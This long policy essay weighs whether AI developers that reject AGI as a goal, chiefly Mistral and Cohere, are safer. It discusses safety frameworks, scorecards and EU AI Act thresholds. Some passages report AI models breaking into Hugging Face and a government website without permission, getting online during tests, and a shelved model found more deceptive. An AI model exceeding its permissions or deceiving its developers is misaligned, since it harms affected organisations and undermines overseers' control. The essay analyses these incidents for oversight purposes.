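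Followers would matter much more if the leaders agreed to slow down together. OpenAI says it will work with other frontier labs on safety standards and push for international rules on when development should slow or stop. In the race model, leaders that act together are effectively one team, and the runner-up is the best developer outside the agreement. That would probably be Moonshot now, whose best model is about three months behind. If the Chinese developers joined too, the runner-up could be Mistral, and its progress would then limit how long the others could wait without losing their lead.

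## Are companies that reject the goal safer?

Mistral and Cohere may put little pressure on the leading labs. Whether their own products are safer is a separate question, and there is a decent case that they are. Both companies train with much less computing power than the leaders and sell products with defined jobs to banks, hospitals and ministries, which complain or sue when something breaks. They also seem less interested in handing AI research over to AI, which could produce more capable systems faster than people can check them.

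There is little evidence for the last point. OpenAI has publicly set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. Mistral and Cohere don't seem to have set such a target. But a company can automate its research without announcing it, and Mistral, which sells coding agents, has an obvious reason to use them on its own code.

### Mistral's change of mind

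The case also assumes that a company keeps rejecting the goal. On 28 May 2026, at its first AI conference, Mistral said it was now working towards AGI, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence* (2026). Mensch said the company wanted the most intelligent systems possible so that, once adapted, they would have the greatest impact on businesses. Two years earlier, he had said he didn't believe in AGI. In June 2026, he called AGI a "poor point concept".

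Mistral released Large 4 a few months later, and it would presumably have been the same model whichever goal the company stated. Anyone who judged Mistral's safety by its stated goal would have had to change their assessment in May, and perhaps change it back in June. Cohere is now a much clearer example of a company that rejects AGI.

### Less computing power

A model trained with less computing power is usually less capable, and new dangers tend to appear first in the most capable models. A company that is months behind can also learn from the leaders' mistakes. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, every other developer had a reason to check how well it isolated its own tests.

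But Mistral uses less computing power because it has less money, and it is trying to change that. In October, Mensch told the radio station France Inter that Mistral had trained Large 4 with far more computing power, so the model could work for hours at a time. He also promised that Mistral would become much better at mathematics in the coming months, Journal du Net reports. Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC that the company was raising money to train "bigger and more powerful models".

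Mensch has also cast doubt on the idea that a smaller budget prevents a company from developing dangerous capabilities. He told a French commission of inquiry that Mistral's models, or Chinese ones, could find the same software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*. He may have been exaggerating, and finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. But if he was right, Mistral had developed part of a dangerous capability despite its small cluster.

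### Who pays for mistakes?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to trust business developers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world gradually, like earlier technologies, and that familiar kinds of regulation can handle most of its risks. They say companies neglect safety when other people bear the consequences, but have a business reason to be careful when they bear the consequences themselves.

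Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars, where they think safety records helped cause companies' success or failure. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

Business AI often works in the same way. If one of Cohere's agents sent a bank's payments to the wrong accounts, the bank would lose money, know whom to blame and be able to cancel the contract. Cohere therefore has a strong reason to prevent that accident. This is probably the best argument for the business developers, but it depends on who their customers are. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell to businesses, so they face the same pressure in that part of their business.

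The argument also works only if the customer is the victim. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy of Large 4 to break into a hospital, the victim is the hospital, which may never learn which model the criminal used. Misuse of an open model looks more like the harms from social media than like a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor write that it is hard to prove that a social media product caused a particular harm, and that market forces arguably failed to make social media companies careful.

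Another gap is military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out of their analysis. Defence work brings in 10% to 15% of Mistral's revenue, AFP reports, and the company has active contracts with the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg. Its smaller models could go into drones and other weapons. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," Mensch said, adding that a defence ministry has far more legitimacy to make them than a supplier.

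That is a reasonable view of how a company should treat an elected government. But it makes safety depend on the customer's judgement, so it matters a great deal who the customer is. Mensch accepts this, and says that Mistral's responsibility is to choose whom it works with, but Mistral gives up most of that choice when it publishes a model's weights.

### Can ordinary testing prevent loss of control?

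Narayanan and Kapoor are least worried about misalignment, in which an AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They argue that organisations try a system on unimportant work before trusting it with more important work. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them "as quickly as possible" would fail an early trial, and its makers would redesign it. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem too, though an important one.

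If they are right, cautious business customers provide a good deal of protection, because a bank is likely to adopt an agent in this gradual way. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is not a normal technology.

This year's incidents are a more useful test. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so an early trial caused the kind of damage that early trials are meant to prevent. But people noticed the attack, and OpenAI then strengthened its controls, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. We can't infer from this whether people would notice in time if a more capable model were better at hiding its actions.

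*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay by the same two writers for the Knight First Amendment Institute, returns to misuse. It points out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. It still opposes heavy restrictions on what companies can release, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Instead, it recommends that governments invest in resilience, for example by helping schools and hospitals find flaws in their own software. These defences have to work whoever built the attacker's model, so the builder's goals become fairly unimportant.

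### Is AGI a bad goal?

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to the goal itself. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. For instance, researchers think they agree on a goal when they don't, present political choices as technical ones, and let money or luck decide what to work on.

The trap that matters most for safety is "generality debt", which means relying on a system's flexibility to put off hard decisions about its purpose. An engineer can test a lift by loading it to its maximum weight, but a system whose maker says it can do anything is much harder to test because nobody has specified the normal conditions of use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing several specific goals at once, chosen with help from other disciplines and the people affected.

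They admit they can't rule out the reply that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. But they think AGI appeals to people largely because it offers one grand vision for the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the word attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it.

This is a good argument for a company that builds a tool to read X-rays and tests it on X-rays, but a weaker one for Cohere and Mistral. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also criticise OpenAI for defining AGI by economic value, and "ROI over AGI" puts economic value first even more openly. Mensch called AGI a "north star" in January. Mistral sells Large 4, a single general model, for many purposes, so the model is about as hard to test as one from a company that often talks about AGI.

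### Models as tools

In October 2023, Mensch thought that whoever built an application with Mistral's first model should be responsible for its safety, and that Mistral should provide tools for restricting the model. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reports that he was defending the model, which would give detailed instructions for making a bomb. "It was not a mistake," he said. He described Mistral's models as tools, "almost as a programming language", which people can also use to write malware.

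This has some merit. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise argue that a model often can't determine whether a request is harmful. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or for stealing passwords, while the company running the application may know who its users are.

But someone writing malware in a programming language has to know how, whereas a model can supply much of the skill, so comparing the two makes less sense as models improve. The comparison also leaves nobody responsible when the person building the application is the criminal. Mistral has since moved away from this position and now advertises how often its Large 4 model refuses malicious requests.

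Frosst, of Cohere, takes a position similar to the one Mensch took in 2023. Romanska (2026), in *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI and building the future*, quotes him telling students at a Cohere-sponsored AI safety school, "Models should do what they're told in the preamble. And that's it." The preamble is the set of instructions a customer writes for the model before anyone uses it. A private business might forbid hacking in its preamble, while a national security agency might want the model to hack to test the agency's own defences.

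A model that reliably followed its preamble would cause fewer accidents. It would also be less likely to escape human control, since it would stop when told to. But it would follow a criminal's preamble as reliably as a bank's, so Frosst's approach works only if the developer also controls who gets the model.

In June, Frosst also dismissed scenarios such as machines escaping their servers as unrealistic. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The models had not copied themselves off their servers, but the break-in makes his confidence look misplaced.

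Mensch told AFP in May that fears of AGI running amok made "absolutely no sense", because Mistral can always unplug its systems. That may be true of systems on Mistral's own servers, but the company published Large 4's weights on 29 October, so it can't rely on unplugging copies that other people run. Its vice president of science has praised open models precisely because nobody can cut off access to them.

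### Narrow models can still be dangerous

A narrow goal doesn't guarantee a safe model, as specialised biology models show. Researchers train them on data such as DNA or protein sequences to predict how a molecule will behave or to design a new one. Most of their makers are universities, nonprofits and drug companies with no interest in building AGI, though Google DeepMind, which made the protein model AlphaFold, is an exception. The models can speed up research on medicines and vaccines, but some of the same abilities could help somebody cause harm.

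In *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools. They put 13 in their highest category of concern, and 8 of those were fully open. Epoch AI surveyed 375 biology models around the same time and found that only about 3% had any safeguards. One exception is Evo 2, a DNA model from the nonprofit Arc Institute. Its developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data.

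Most of these tools are hard to use without scientific training. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill to turn a design into a working weapon, and governments can intervene at each of those points.

Not aiming for AGI doesn't seem to have made the developers more careful about misuse. If anything, a scientist who thinks of dangerous AI as something OpenAI builds may be less likely to add safeguards. Loss of control is much less of a worry with these models, because a program that predicts protein shapes doesn't browse the web or run commands unless somebody connects it to an agent that does.

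### Is the fear just marketing?

Mensch is less charitable about why his rivals talk about catastrophe, and in June 2026 he accused them of a "marketing of fear". According to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic want regulation simply to stop competitors from catching up. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, argued in September that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" shouldn't be in charge of making AI safe, according to The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026). Pineau joked to AFP that Cohere might get "a lot more air time" if it made similar warnings.

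Some critics who don't sell AI models agree. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who met in 1953 and decided to ask for more research instead of disputing the evidence against smoking. He argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophes to distract politicians from discrimination and deepfakes. Several of them called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none stopped developing them.

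This is a fair reason to distrust an executive's motives, but people can have bad motives for saying true things. It is also a weak argument against people who leave. Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Riehl, 2026, *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?*), which was poor marketing for Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, then said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Mensch and Gomez have a motive as well, because a company trying to catch up has a lot to lose from a slowdown.

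By late September, Mensch's accusation had changed from fearmongering to negligence, and he told CNBC that the American safety debate was a cover for that negligence. He said that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", so companies need to contain and monitor them, and that Mistral gives its customers systems for doing so. Mensch is describing, in milder terms, the same problem that worries Christiano, but they disagree about how bad it could get and whether containment will work.

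### The record of the labs that want AGI

Mensch had several examples of negligence to cite besides the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website without permission in September. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had got online three times during tests and entered an organisation's real systems each time. Mistral and Cohere have no comparable incidents on public record.

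The lack of reported escapes at Mistral and Cohere counts in their favour, but only slightly. The leading labs have more capable models and run more tests of dangerous abilities, so they have more chances to see something go wrong. Suppose one company runs 100 such tests and a model escapes in 3 of them. A second company with the same escape rate that runs only 5 tests has an 86% chance of seeing no escapes. Mistral and Cohere would have the same record if they had simply tested less. Anthropic disclosed its own cases rather than concealing them.

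The leading labs have also shown that a bad test result can stop a release. On 28 September, the day before Mensch's interview, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet the company's safety standards. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

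The cancellation could support either answer. In trying to build the most capable AI in the world, OpenAI had produced a model it considered unfit to release, and a company with more modest aims might never have built it. But OpenAI had also looked for the problem and acted on what it found. A week later, before its outside testers had finished their work, Mistral promised to publish Large 4's weights within the month. The promise made any delay embarrassing, and Mistral kept it, though it might have broken it if the testers had found something terrible.

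### Three types of danger

Rejecting AGI probably helps most with loss of control, in which people can't correct or stop an AI, provided that the company actually avoids the most capable autonomous systems. It probably helps less with misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm, and with ordinary accidents in use.

| Danger | Where rejecting the goal plausibly lowers the risk | Where it makes no difference |
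|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The company sells only narrow products that are little use to a criminal, such as an invoice sorter | The company trains a general coding model or a specialised biology model with dangerous uses, especially if it publishes the weights |
| Loss of control | The company stays well behind the most capable models and doesn't try to automate AI research | The company builds agents that work alone for hours and tries to catch up with the leaders, as Mistral does |
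| Accidents in use | The company gives each product a specific job, tests it on that job and answers to customers who bear the losses | The company sells one general model for many purposes, or the losses fall on people who aren't its customers |

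## Do voluntary safety frameworks and scorecards miss these companies?

Companies write their own safety frameworks, and outsiders try to grade those frameworks, or the companies' conduct more generally, in scorecards. Both are voluntary, and a company doesn't have to want AGI to publish a framework or appear on a scorecard. But a framework covers only the risks that the company takes seriously. Cohere's framework sets aside catastrophic risks, and Mistral doesn't seem to have published one. Scorecards can also miss companies, since they grade only those that someone chose to include.

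### How a framework works

Under a voluntary safety framework, a company first names a risk, for example that its model could help criminals break into computers. It then sets a threshold, a level of ability at which the risk would be unacceptable without extra safeguards. It tests each new model, and if a model crosses the threshold, the company adds those safeguards or holds the model back.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) recommends a stricter kind of framework that borrows from aviation and nuclear power. The company first decides how much risk it will accept, stated as the probability and severity of a harm. It then pairs a measurement of the model's abilities with a measurement of its safeguards. Suppose a company decides that any model able to solve more than half of a set of hacking tasks needs safeguards that block 99% of malicious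 requests. If its next model solves 60% of the tasks and the safeguards block only 97% of the requests, the rules it chose before it had a finished product to sell require it to improve the safeguards or delay the release.

A company that doubts a risk has no reason to set a threshold for it in a voluntary safety framework. If it thinks AI hacking is speculative and sets no threshold for it, no test result can cross one, and the company could release a model with weak safeguards without breaking any of its own rules. It might do this in good faith, whether or not it aims at AGI.

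Companies that take severe risks seriously also have gaps in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has listed yet. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases like "may consider" for big decisions such as pausing development. As described earlier, some frameworks also let a company relax its safeguards if its rivals are less careful.

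### What the companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Cohere and Mistral among them, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

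AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) requires a framework to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them, explain how the company chose those thresholds, and give examples. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds.

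The commitments define frontier AI as general-purpose models that can handle a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. A company therefore can't avoid the commitments by saying it isn't building AGI, but it might by arguing that its models are less capable than the best. Read strictly, the definition would exclude Large 4, which was well short of the best models in October. Mistral would have trouble making this argument, though, because it signed up as a frontier developer and announced Large 4 under the heading "Frontier performance".

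A company's stated goal appears to be a poor guide to whether it publishes a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, includes ten of the sixteen original signatories. Mistral signed but has not published one. Neither has Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu, although it aims for AGI and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke at the time of the "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". DeepSeek also aims for AGI and has no published framework, while Cohere has one.

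The companies had also promised to do more than publish something. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their commitments, found that most of the sixteen had not done everything they agreed to.

### What Cohere's framework leaves out

Cohere published its framework on 11 February 2025, in time for the French summit. Cohere (2025) divides the risks from its models into malicious use, such as cybercrime, and harmful outputs in ordinary use, such as a biased summary of a job applicant's CV. It then rates the likelihood and severity of each harm in a business setting. It rates discrimination in hiring as high for both. It rates malicious code as high to very high in severity but low in likelihood, because employers usually control what their staff do with company software.

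Cohere's low risk rating is sensible for the customers it expects to have, such as a bank's employees, but it would be wrong for a thief who stole the model or a criminal who opened an account under a false name. Cohere says the same model would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. It also says it watches for abuse and revokes access where it can see how people use its models. When a customer runs a model privately, Cohere can't see how it is used and leaves the monitoring to the customer.

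Cohere's framework has no thresholds for catastrophic risks, though it describes how other companies set them for abilities related to nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication. Cohere considers the research immature. It says studies of biological weapons, for example, had looked at whether a model gives people information but neglected the other steps an attacker would need to take, and hadn't systematically compared models with the internet. Cohere therefore limits itself to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", and said in its announcement that "We are not focused on speculative risks".

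Cohere's criticism of the biology research was reasonable, and Kapoor and Bommasani had made a similar one about studies of open models. But weak evidence about a severe danger is a reason to run a better test, and Cohere doesn't commit to one in its framework.

Cohere's "bright line" for releasing a model is that tests must show no significant regressions compared with its previous models. This is a good way to catch a model that has got worse, but it could easily miss one that has become more dangerous. Suppose Cohere's old model refused 95% of requests for malicious code and wrote clumsy code when it complied. If the new model also refuses 95% but writes working exploits when it complies, the refusal rate hasn't regressed, yet the requests that get through can do far more damage. The Seoul commitments asked for a level of risk that the company would find intolerable, and comparing a new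 model with earlier ones doesn't set that level.

Hacking now deserves a threshold by Cohere's own standard, because the danger is known, measurable and observable. In February 2025, a company could reasonably call AI-written exploits speculative. Since then, researchers have measured them with tests such as ExploitGym, and OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face. Cohere said it would update its framework as practices developed, but METR's list shows revisions to the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI and none to Cohere's. Cohere could add a threshold for hacking without changing its view of AGI.

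### Mistral's missing framework

Mistral missed the February 2025 deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, looked for a framework in the first half of 2026 and didn't find one. Mistral doesn't appear to have published one since. It may have given one to the EU's AI Office, because it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires this. But outsiders can't check a private document, and the companies in Seoul promised to publish their frameworks.

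For its release of Large 4, Mistral examined the risk of misuse by arranging red-teaming and measuring refusals. But it doesn't seem to have said what result would have made it keep the weights private. Without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell whether the model passed, or whether any result would have counted as a failure.

According to Constantin, Mensch told CNBC in September that Mistral would not slow down. Taken literally, this conflicts with Mistral's agreement in Seoul to stop developing a model if it couldn't make the risks tolerable. But he may only have meant that he saw no reason to slow down at the time.

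### How SaferAI marked the frameworks

Stelling and her co-authors work at SaferAI, the nonprofit that tested GLM-5.2's refusals. They graded the twelve frameworks available in 2025 against 65 criteria, which cover how well a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

The marks are low partly because the criteria come from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 51%. The study also measures what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Cohere's 8% means that its document contains little of what SaferAI was looking for, and a careful company that wrote a thin document would get the same mark.

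SaferAI did not rank Mistral because Mistral had published no safety framework to rate. Cohere came last because the framework it published was weak. A reader who saw only the ranking might conclude that Cohere had done the least, when Mistral had done less. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so Cohere's place may have changed.

### Who gets onto a scorecard?

Early attempts to track AI developers started from their goals. In 2017 Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, published a survey of 45 projects in 30 countries that were trying to build AGI. He searched earlier surveys, a journal and a conference series devoted to AGI, online lists and the web, and recorded details including each project's size, goals and interest in safety. The institute repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 active projects in 37 countries.

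This method made sense in 2017, when no system had broad abilities to measure and a project's intentions were the best available clue. But it mostly finds people who talk about AGI. It picked up small academic projects with little prospect of building anything dangerous, and it would be a bad way to find a company like Cohere. Mistral didn't exist until 2023, so a 2017 search could not have included it.

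Benchmarks now give scorecards a better starting point for choosing companies. For the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute started with a leaderboard of the most capable models as of 11 April. It also considered whether companies were still investing in frontier systems, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It chose nine companies, including Mistral, which was new to the index and whose location counted in its favour.

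In borderline cases, a company's goals can still affect whether the Institute includes it. DeepSeek didn't have a model in the top ten when the Institute chose which companies to include, but the Institute kept it for one more edition "in recognition of its sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research". A company with an equally good model and no interest in superintelligence wouldn't have had that advantage.

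Cohere isn't in the Index. The Institute doesn't say why, but Cohere is Canadian, and North America already had several companies with stronger models. Leaving out a weaker developer is reasonable if the aim is to cover the most capable models, but it means the Index has no grade for the clearest example of a company that rejects AGI.

### Why Mistral came last

The Index uses 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence. Each graded the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averaged the results. Mistral scored 0.33 on a scale that goes up to 4.3, followed by DeepSeek with 0.47 and xAI with 0.65. All three got an F. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. Mistral got an F in five domains and a D- for sharing information.

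One indicator assesses whether "companies developing AGI" have published credible strategies for catastrophic risks. A company that rejects AGI could fairly object that this indicator doesn't apply to it. Mistral would have had trouble making that objection, because it announced on 28 May that it was working towards AGI, six days before the Institute stopped collecting evidence. The reviewers don't seem to have excused any company because of its stated goal. The Institute criticises Mistral for its leaders' beliefs, saying that they consistently downplay frontier risks.

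The wording also made little difference to the result. The indicator is one of four in the existential safety domain, where six of the nine companies got an F. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so Mistral's six must add up to about 2 (0.33 × 6). Even if Mistral scored zero in existential safety and the Institute dropped the whole domain, Mistral would average at most 0.40 over the other five, and DeepSeek would still be slightly ahead.

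| Assessment | How a company gets in | Cohere | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | It agrees to sign | Signed; published a framework without catastrophic-risk thresholds | Signed; no published framework found |
| SaferAI's marks (2025) | It has published a framework | 8%, last of twelve | No score |
| AI Safety Index (Summer 2026) | Capable models, continued investment, region | Not included | 0.33 out of 4.3, last of nine |

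### Is the grade fair?

Mistral scored lower partly because it was one of four companies that didn't answer the 35-question survey the Institute sent in April. The reviewers had less evidence to go on, and answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. Ten indicators are about sharing information, and many of the others depend on what a company has published. The Institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. On governance, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at Mistral. A small company with good habits and nobody to write policy documents could score badly for the same reason.

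Silence explains only part of Mistral's low score. The current harms domain includes safety benchmarks that outsiders can run, and the Institute says Mistral's and DeepSeek's models did much worse than the others. Open weights may have lowered Mistral's score here, since one indicator measures whether a company stops people from removing its safeguards by fine-tuning (further training). But Z.ai and Alibaba also publish weights, and both got a C- in this domain. Large 4, which came out months after the reviewers finished, might do better than Mistral's earlier models.

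eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely particular models perform, and are more useful for judging how a company runs itself. Anthropic's score is eight times Mistral's, but that ratio doesn't measure how dangerous their models are relative to each other. Anthropic's models are much more capable, so they could do more harm if the company's precautions failed.

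A more awkward objection is that the Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. Some of the reviewers are campaigners too. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth advocacy group, and David Krueger initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but it keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether the campaigners graded Mistral more harshly than the other reviewers did.

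The Index plausibly favours companies whose leaders share the Institute's fears. One indicator covers whether they publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, so Mensch probably loses marks for his opinions. That is a questionable thing to measure, especially as the Institute found that reassuring public statements from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match how their companies behaved. It is less plausible that the reviewers simply disliked the race to superintelligence, because they would then have had more reason to mark down OpenAI, which came second, than Mistral.

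Mistral also got an F in the risk assessment domain, which is much less open to this complaint. That domain covers whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, lets independent experts test them before release, and pays people who find flaws. Mensch could do all of that while thinking AGI is a poor concept and extinction is a fantasy.

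## Which laws reach these companies?

Safety frameworks are voluntary, but laws apply whether or not a company agrees with them. The EU's AI Act covers Mistral and Cohere because they offer general-purpose models in Europe, and Mistral Large 4 is probably big enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules too. The American state laws on advanced AI start at ten times the training compute of those stricter rules, so they almost certainly don't cover Large 4. None of these laws depends on whether a company is trying to build AGI.

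### What brings a model under the EU's rules

The AI Act regulates AI models separately from the products that people build with them. Its rules for models apply to general-purpose models, which it defines as those that show "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. The definition applies however the company sells the model, even if the company calls it an office assistant.

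Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these rules, uses a rough substitute. According to the law firm Steptoe, the office counts a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ operations (FLOP) and the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Large 4 easily meets both conditions. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that a model trained only to play chess or transcribe speech would be too narrow to count, even with ten times that much compute.

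This test could miss some specialised models with dangerous uses. Evo 2, the DNA model described earlier, probably falls outside the rules because it writes genetic sequences instead of sentences. If AMI Labs builds a system that plans a robot's movements and never produces text or video, the rough test won't settle whether the rules apply, and lawyers will have to argue about how general the system is. LeCun's view that no intelligence is truly general wouldn't exempt the company, because the Act requires only significant generality.

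The EU AI Act's strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria such as its size, its benchmark results and how widely people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a wide reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, a threshold that a business developer could meet sooner than a research lab.

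A developer of a systemic-risk model has to test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. A company whose model passes 10²⁵ operations in training can try to persuade the Commission that the model is an exception. Mistral's best argument would be that Large 4 is well behind the leading models, but this would be awkward because Mistral advertises Large 4 as one of the top five models on the Cyber Index. Saying that AGI is a poor concept wouldn't help, because it isn't evidence about the model.

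### Is Large 4 over the line?

Mistral doesn't seem to have published a figure for Large 4's training compute, but there are two ways to estimate it. The first uses the size of the model and the amount of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. With 49 billion active parameters, Large 4 would cross 10²⁵ operations after about 34 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ after about 340 trillion.

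Mistral hasn't said how many tokens it used either. Alibaba said it trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion. That many tokens would put Large 4 at 1.06 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the European threshold, while 15 trillion would put it at less than half the threshold.

The second method uses the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

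Mistral says it used 3,800 chips. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, gives a rounder figure of 4,000 and says training took roughly two months. A Grace Blackwell chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers have traditionally used for training. No training run gets close to that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. A reasonable guess for a well-run one is 35% of the top speed. On those assumptions, Mistral's cluster would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 35 days and 10²⁶ in about 350.

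Many developers now do part of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise and about twice as fast. This makes a big difference to the estimate:

| Assumptions for 60 days on 3,800 chips | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, 20% of top speed | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 16-bit arithmetic, 35% of top speed | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit arithmetic, 35% of top speed | 3.4 × 10²⁵ |
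| 8-bit arithmetic, 100% of top speed (unrealistic) | 9.8 × 10²⁵ |

The three weeks of reinforcement learning after the preview also count, because the Act adds up all the compute used in training. At the rate in the second row, they would add at most 0.6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

Large 4 is therefore probably, but not certainly, over the European threshold. The second row would imply about 59 trillion tokens, which is a lot of text, so Mistral may have used its chips less efficiently than the table's middle rows assume. We can be much more confident that Large 4 is below 10²⁶, since even the unrealistic row is below that figure.

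Mistral knows whether it has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. But the Commission mostly has to rely on what the company reports. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories complain that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

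### What the Code of Practice asks of Mistral

The Act's duties are broad, so in July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice that describes in detail how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way. Mistral and Cohere signed. The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security that applies only to models with systemic risk. If Large 4 is below the threshold and the Commission doesn't designate it, Mistral would have no obligations to the AI Office under the safety chapter for that model, even though it signed the Code.

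If Large 4 is above the threshold, the safety chapter requires much more than Mistral has shown the public. Mistral must write a framework that defines levels of risk in advance and specifies which ones it would accept. It must test the model against that framework, usually with help from independent evaluators, and send the AI Office a report on the results around the time it puts the model on the market. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.

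The biggest difference from a voluntary framework is that the company can't choose which risks to assess. The Code names four that every signatory with such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Mistral would have to assess loss of control even though Mensch says that fears of AI running amok make no sense. Cohere's policy of leaving out "speculative" risks would also be inadequate if one of its models reached the Code's threshold.

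The Code also requires a company to assign responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. The company has to describe this division in its framework and give the people involved enough staff, money, information and computing power. At Mistral, this ought to mean that the people who wanted to publish Large 4 on schedule were not the only ones judging whether it was safe to publish.

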